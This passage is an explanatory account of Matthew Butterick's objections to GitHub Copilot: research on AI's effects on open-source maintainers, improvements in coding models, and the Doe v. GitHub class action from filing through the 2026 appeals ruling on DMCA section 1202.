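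Butterick quoted the paper's warning that open source "cannot survive widespread AI adoption" if developers' revenue depends entirely on direct users. The outcome would change if developers could also earn something from AI users. If 70 per cent of use went through AI, each AI user would have to bring in at least 84 per cent as much revenue as a direct user for developers to keep starting projects at the old rate. The economists suggest that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to use, as Spotify does with musicians. This is close to the paid participation that Butterick said in 2022 he could accept, but maintainers would be paid for use of their software rather than for training data.

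### Projects that close their doors

Researchers have so far observed projects restricting access. On a mailing list that Afroz and colleagues studied, mentors wrote that they had stopped assigning issues, or had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years. Some groups within the Python community were taking a year off because of burnout. The project behind Ghostty, a terminal program, requires contributors to disclose their use of AI and to understand the code they submit. In a survey of 229 people who work on open source, 73 per cent said they were likely to tighten automatic checks and 71 per cent to close suspicious submissions without review. Only 34 per cent said they were likely to bring in more people to sort submissions.

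The researchers worry that such defences will also turn away real beginners. A project could look healthy for years while losing the people who would have become its next maintainers. Butterick feared much the same loss of fresh minds, but in this case maintainers would be shutting out newcomers because too many submissions had arrived. This is still a forecast, since the researchers have measured the extra submissions and the lower merge rates but not a later shortage of maintainers.

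### The tool that was supposed to get worse

Butterick expected Copilot to end up as "a spiraling ouroboros of garbage code", after the mythical snake that eats its own tail. Coding models have instead become much better since 2022. SWE-bench tests whether a model can resolve real issues from GitHub projects. Koren and colleagues report that Claude 2, the best model in the original results, solved 1.96 per cent of them, and that by early 2026 Claude 4.5 solved 74.2 per cent. In the E2E-SWE test, newer models built some whole projects from scratch.

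Butterick could say that the decline was supposed to come after open-source projects had withered, which has not happened. But he gave little reason to think a model's ability must depend on the health of those projects. Researchers can also improve models by running the code the models write and rewarding what works, which reduces the need for new human examples. The economists' paper does not support him on this point, because it takes the ability of AI tools as given, so poorer open-source code cannot reduce it.

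*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found coding agents "already ubiquitous" in its sample of new projects, and agents had built many of them almost entirely. Any company that trains a model on recent public code will therefore train it on a good deal of other models' output, so one part of the loop has formed.

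## How did people respond to the plan to sue, and what became of the claim?

On the investigation site, Butterick asked to hear from programmers who had stored open-source code on GitHub, people who owned copyrights, patents or other rights in such code, groups representing its authors, and anyone who had used Copilot. Seventeen days later, he and Saveri's firm filed a class action, in which a few plaintiffs can represent everyone with the same grievance. They sued on behalf of two plaintiffs, both named in the case as "J. Doe". According to Bloomberg Law, the plaintiffs stayed anonymous because Butterick and Saveri had reported death threats after announcing the investigation.

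### From broken licences to legal claims

When he announced the suit, Butterick (2022) wrote that the defendants had violated the rights of people who shared code under 11 popular licences, all of which require attribution. The class covered US residents who owned a copyright in work offered under one of the licences GitHub suggests to its users, and who had stored such work in a public GitHub repository since the start of 2015. Jonathan Corbet (2022) pointed out in *Class action against GitHub Copilot*, on the Linux news site LWN, that this definition seemed to exclude developers whose code was on GitHub only because somebody else had put it there.

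The lawyers turned Butterick's licence argument into two main claims. In the first, for breach of contract, the plaintiffs treated each open-source licence as a contract and alleged that GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI had broken its terms. The second was brought under section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. That section forbids intentionally removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name, a copyright notice or licence terms, from a protected work.

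The plaintiffs did not claim copyright infringement, although that is the usual way to enforce an open-source licence. If they had, the defendants would have immediately raised fair use as a defence. US authors must also normally register a work with the Copyright Office before they can sue for infringement, and few open-source programmers do. Section 1202 has no such requirement, and it allows damages of at least $2,500 for each violation. But it required the plaintiffs to show that somebody had removed copyright information.

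The plaintiffs estimated the damages under section 1202 alone at more than $9 billion. They assumed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one unlawful suggestion, and counted each suggestion as three violations because it lacked the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms. A 2021 GitHub study had found that Copilot reproduced existing code about once in every ten weeks of a person's use, so one copied passage per user was a reasonable guess. Assuming that all of these passages were unlawful was much bolder, because some may have had no copyright protection or may have belonged to people outside the class.

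Butterick's argument about open-source communities almost disappeared from the lawsuit. Its nearest counterpart was a claim of tortious interference, or wrongfully interfering with other people's contracts. Corbet took this as a complaint that GitHub was using free software to compete with the people who wrote it. But the wording quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, concerns licences rather than lost contributors. In it, the plaintiffs alleged that the defendants had interfered between authors and the public "by concealing the License Terms". The plaintiffs also alleged unfair competition, which Corbet considered mostly a restatement of their other charges.

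Nobody asked the court to decide whether Copilot would draw people away from open-source projects. The plaintiffs asked for an injunction that would make Copilot show the attribution and licence with its code. This might have helped open-source communities indirectly, since a programmer who knows which project a function came from can report a bug there.

### Money or compliance

The day after the filing, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity, told the plaintiffs in *On the filing of the Class Action Law Suit over GitHub's Copilot* (2022) that it shared their "frustration and anger" at Microsoft and GitHub. Butterick and Saveri's firm had consulted the Conservancy before suing and explained that their clients wanted to move fast. The Conservancy had referred them to enforcement principles it wrote with the Free Software Foundation, one of which is that enforcement "must never prioritize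 financial gain". It now asked the plaintiffs to endorse those principles publicly.

The Conservancy thought there were many strong claims to bring, but it worried that a win could still hurt free software if the remedy didn't change GitHub's behaviour. Copyleft is meant to give users the same rights as developers, and users gain nothing if a company pays damages and then carries on as before. The Conservancy also reminded its readers that people who bring a class action are asking to act for everyone in the class. Most of those readers were likely to be members, since nearly all free software was probably in Copilot's training data.

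Kuhn later told Bloomberg Law that the lawyers had discussed making the Software Freedom Conservancy a named plaintiff. He said the talks failed because the lawyers were more interested in getting money for programmers than in changing the system. Butterick declined to address this, so only Kuhn's side is public. The complaint is consistent with either motive, since it lists a request for an injunction first, then attorney's fees and nine requests for damages. In a later post, the Conservancy still hoped the case would strengthen the legal precedent for copyleft.

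Corbet agreed with the Conservancy about money but was more pessimistic about the suit. Corbet wrote that American class actions often earn the lawyers millions and everyone else a $5 coupon. If this one succeeded, other lawyers would copy it, and the threat of huge claims could scare people and companies away from free software. If it ended in a settlement, as most such suits do, GitHub could pay without admitting anything and the legal questions would stay open. Corbet called such a settlement "perhaps a worst-case scenario". That has not happened so far, because the defendants fought the section 1202 claim to an appeals court ruling.

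Corbet also suggested that a machine might deserve the same forgiveness as a human programmer who unintentionally recreates something they once read. A reader replied that the comparison supported the opposite conclusion, because a person may read and remember any code they like but can still infringe copyright by writing out a memorised passage. The reader expected courts to treat Copilot's output the same way. Butterick drew a similar distinction between training and output.

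Other readers argued over what should happen if the suit succeeded. One wanted all of Copilot's output to be under the GPL. A developer who uses a permissive licence objected that Microsoft had probably trained on his code too, and that he did not want the results under the GPL. Another pointed out that some copyleft licences are incompatible with each other, so if Copilot's output derived from code under all of them, nobody could lawfully distribute it. The class included people on every side of this argument, and an order to show attribution was probably the most that all of them could have accepted.

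### Supporters

The suit also had admirers, although few explained their reasons at as much length as the critics did. Drew DeVault had offered in June to join a class action if GitHub did not change its practices. Bloomberg Law reports that many people in the industry praised Butterick for suing. Russ Mitchell, a technology writer who had worked with him at Red Hat, thought Butterick saw litigation as a way to keep AI from becoming the property of "a few tech bros and billionaires".

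Butterick told Bloomberg Law that he did not mind most of the criticism and that he might make some mistakes. He considered the AI companies opaque, and thought a lawyer's job was to "poke and prod" until the truth came out. He also said programmers should use the legal tools they already had rather than wait for better laws. This is a fair reply to Corbet, who wanted the free-software world and others to reach a consensus on machine learning and copyright but did not propose another way to get there. GitHub had already told the Conservancy that it saw no use in further talks.

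The suit later gained support from outside the software industry when the publishers' association STM joined the Authors Guild and two other trade groups in a brief to the appeals court. They had their own interest in the case because text is easy to alter slightly, so a narrow reading of section 1202 would also leave books and articles with less protection.

### Doubts about the law

Kate Downing, an open-source lawyer, questioned the claims themselves. Like Franklin Graves, Downing thought GitHub could defend itself with its terms of service, which give the company its own licence to uploaded code. The plaintiffs read the same terms as a promise not to sell or distribute people's code outside GitHub.

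The definition of the class made this defence more important. The class covered people who had stored their own work on GitHub, and so had accepted its terms. Someone whose code was uploaded by a stranger had never given GitHub that permission, but was apparently not in the class. OpenAI would find it harder to use this defence, because the agreement was between GitHub and its users.

Downing also noted that short or purely functional code may not qualify for copyright. Corbet made the same objection to one of the main examples in the complaint, a JavaScript function from a textbook that checks whether a number is even. Butterick's prime-number test has the same weakness. The class could also include people whom Copilot had not harmed, such as programmers whose code it had never repeated.

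Another open-source lawyer, whom The Stack consulted when Copilot first appeared in 2021, thought that training did not break any licence, because every open-source licence lets people use the code for any purpose. If so, the plaintiffs could not win on training alone, though they could still complain about the output.

*The GitHub Copilot Lawsuit Threatens Open Source and Human Progress*, a post on boxofcables.dev, argued that a successful lawsuit could harm open-source developers, who depend on fair use themselves. Fair use protects projects such as Wine, which reimplements Windows's programming interfaces so that Windows programs can run on other systems. It probably also covers people who paste snippets from Stack Overflow without credit. If a court narrowed fair use to stop Copilot, "copyright trolls" could sue small projects over minor lapses, and only large corporations could afford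 the legal help needed to train an AI model.

The author had the investigation site in mind and also expected patent claims, but the plaintiffs brought none. They did not claim copyright infringement either, so the court had little opportunity to narrow fair use. But a win under section 1202 could have had a similar effect. If code could violate the law merely by resembling older code and lacking its notice, human programmers would be at risk as well as Copilot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, later opposed the plaintiffs on appeal for much the same reason.

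### "Remove or alter"

Jon Tigar, the federal judge in the case, dismissed most of the claims in May 2023. *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, a case summary by Knowing Machines, a research project on AI training data, lists tortious interference among them. The unfair-competition claim, the last one that even loosely reflected the community argument, was also gone by the time the case reached the appeals court.

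The core of the section 1202 claim lasted longer. Tigar dismissed it, let the plaintiffs rewrite it, and dismissed it again in an order that became public in July 2024. The blog post *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024), on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, explains that Tigar required Copilot's output to be identical to the original work, not just substantially similar, and that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged identical copies.

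Under such a rule, a trivial change can defeat the claim. A GitHub engineer had called Copilot's version of Tim Davis's matrix routine "similar, but different", and a difference of that kind would have been enough to defeat it. STM and its allies argued that the rule conflicted with the wording and purpose of the statute. Tigar let the contract claim stand. Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* quoted a GitHub spokesperson as saying the company was confident that Copilot followed the law.

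An appeal normally has to wait until the whole case is over, but Tigar certified the dismissal for an early appeal on 27 September 2024 (Sinatra, 2024, *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*). Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the argument in February 2026 and ruled against the plaintiffs on 16 September.

In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Eric Miller (2026) first accepted that the plaintiffs had standing, meaning enough at stake to sue. The plaintiffs had by then added examples of Copilot reproducing their own code "essentially verbatim", and the judges found that they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. This answered part of Downing's objection, at least for the named plaintiffs.

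The claim failed because of the words "remove or alter". Someone who downloads Davis's file, deletes his name from the top and publishes the rest has removed copyright information from a copy of his work, but someone who writes a new file that closely resembles his and never puts a name on it has not. Miller concluded that, on the plaintiffs' own account, Copilot did the latter, because it generates new code from statistical patterns and the new code never contained the notices. Programmers had made much the same point about the model in June 2022, when they objected to Butterick's chain of custody for code.

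The plaintiffs also had a theory that the defendants violated section 1202 while using the code for training. The judges refused to consider it because the plaintiffs had forfeited it. This theory would have fit the statute better in one respect, since the files people uploaded to GitHub often did carry notices.

Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the ruling as a big win for programmers and internet users. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had filed a brief supporting GitHub, said in the headline of its article *Doe v. Github* (2026) that the court had saved AI training. That overstates the ruling, because the judges did not decide the theory about training. The article's text is more careful than its headline. It explains that AI-generated code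 can still lead to liability, and that a close resemblance can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice.

Two claims for breach of contract remain. The claim that the defendants broke the open-source licences is closest to what Butterick wrote in June 2022, and does not require proof that anyone removed a notice. No court has yet decided whether Copilot broke those licences, and the judges in this case have not ruled on fair use.
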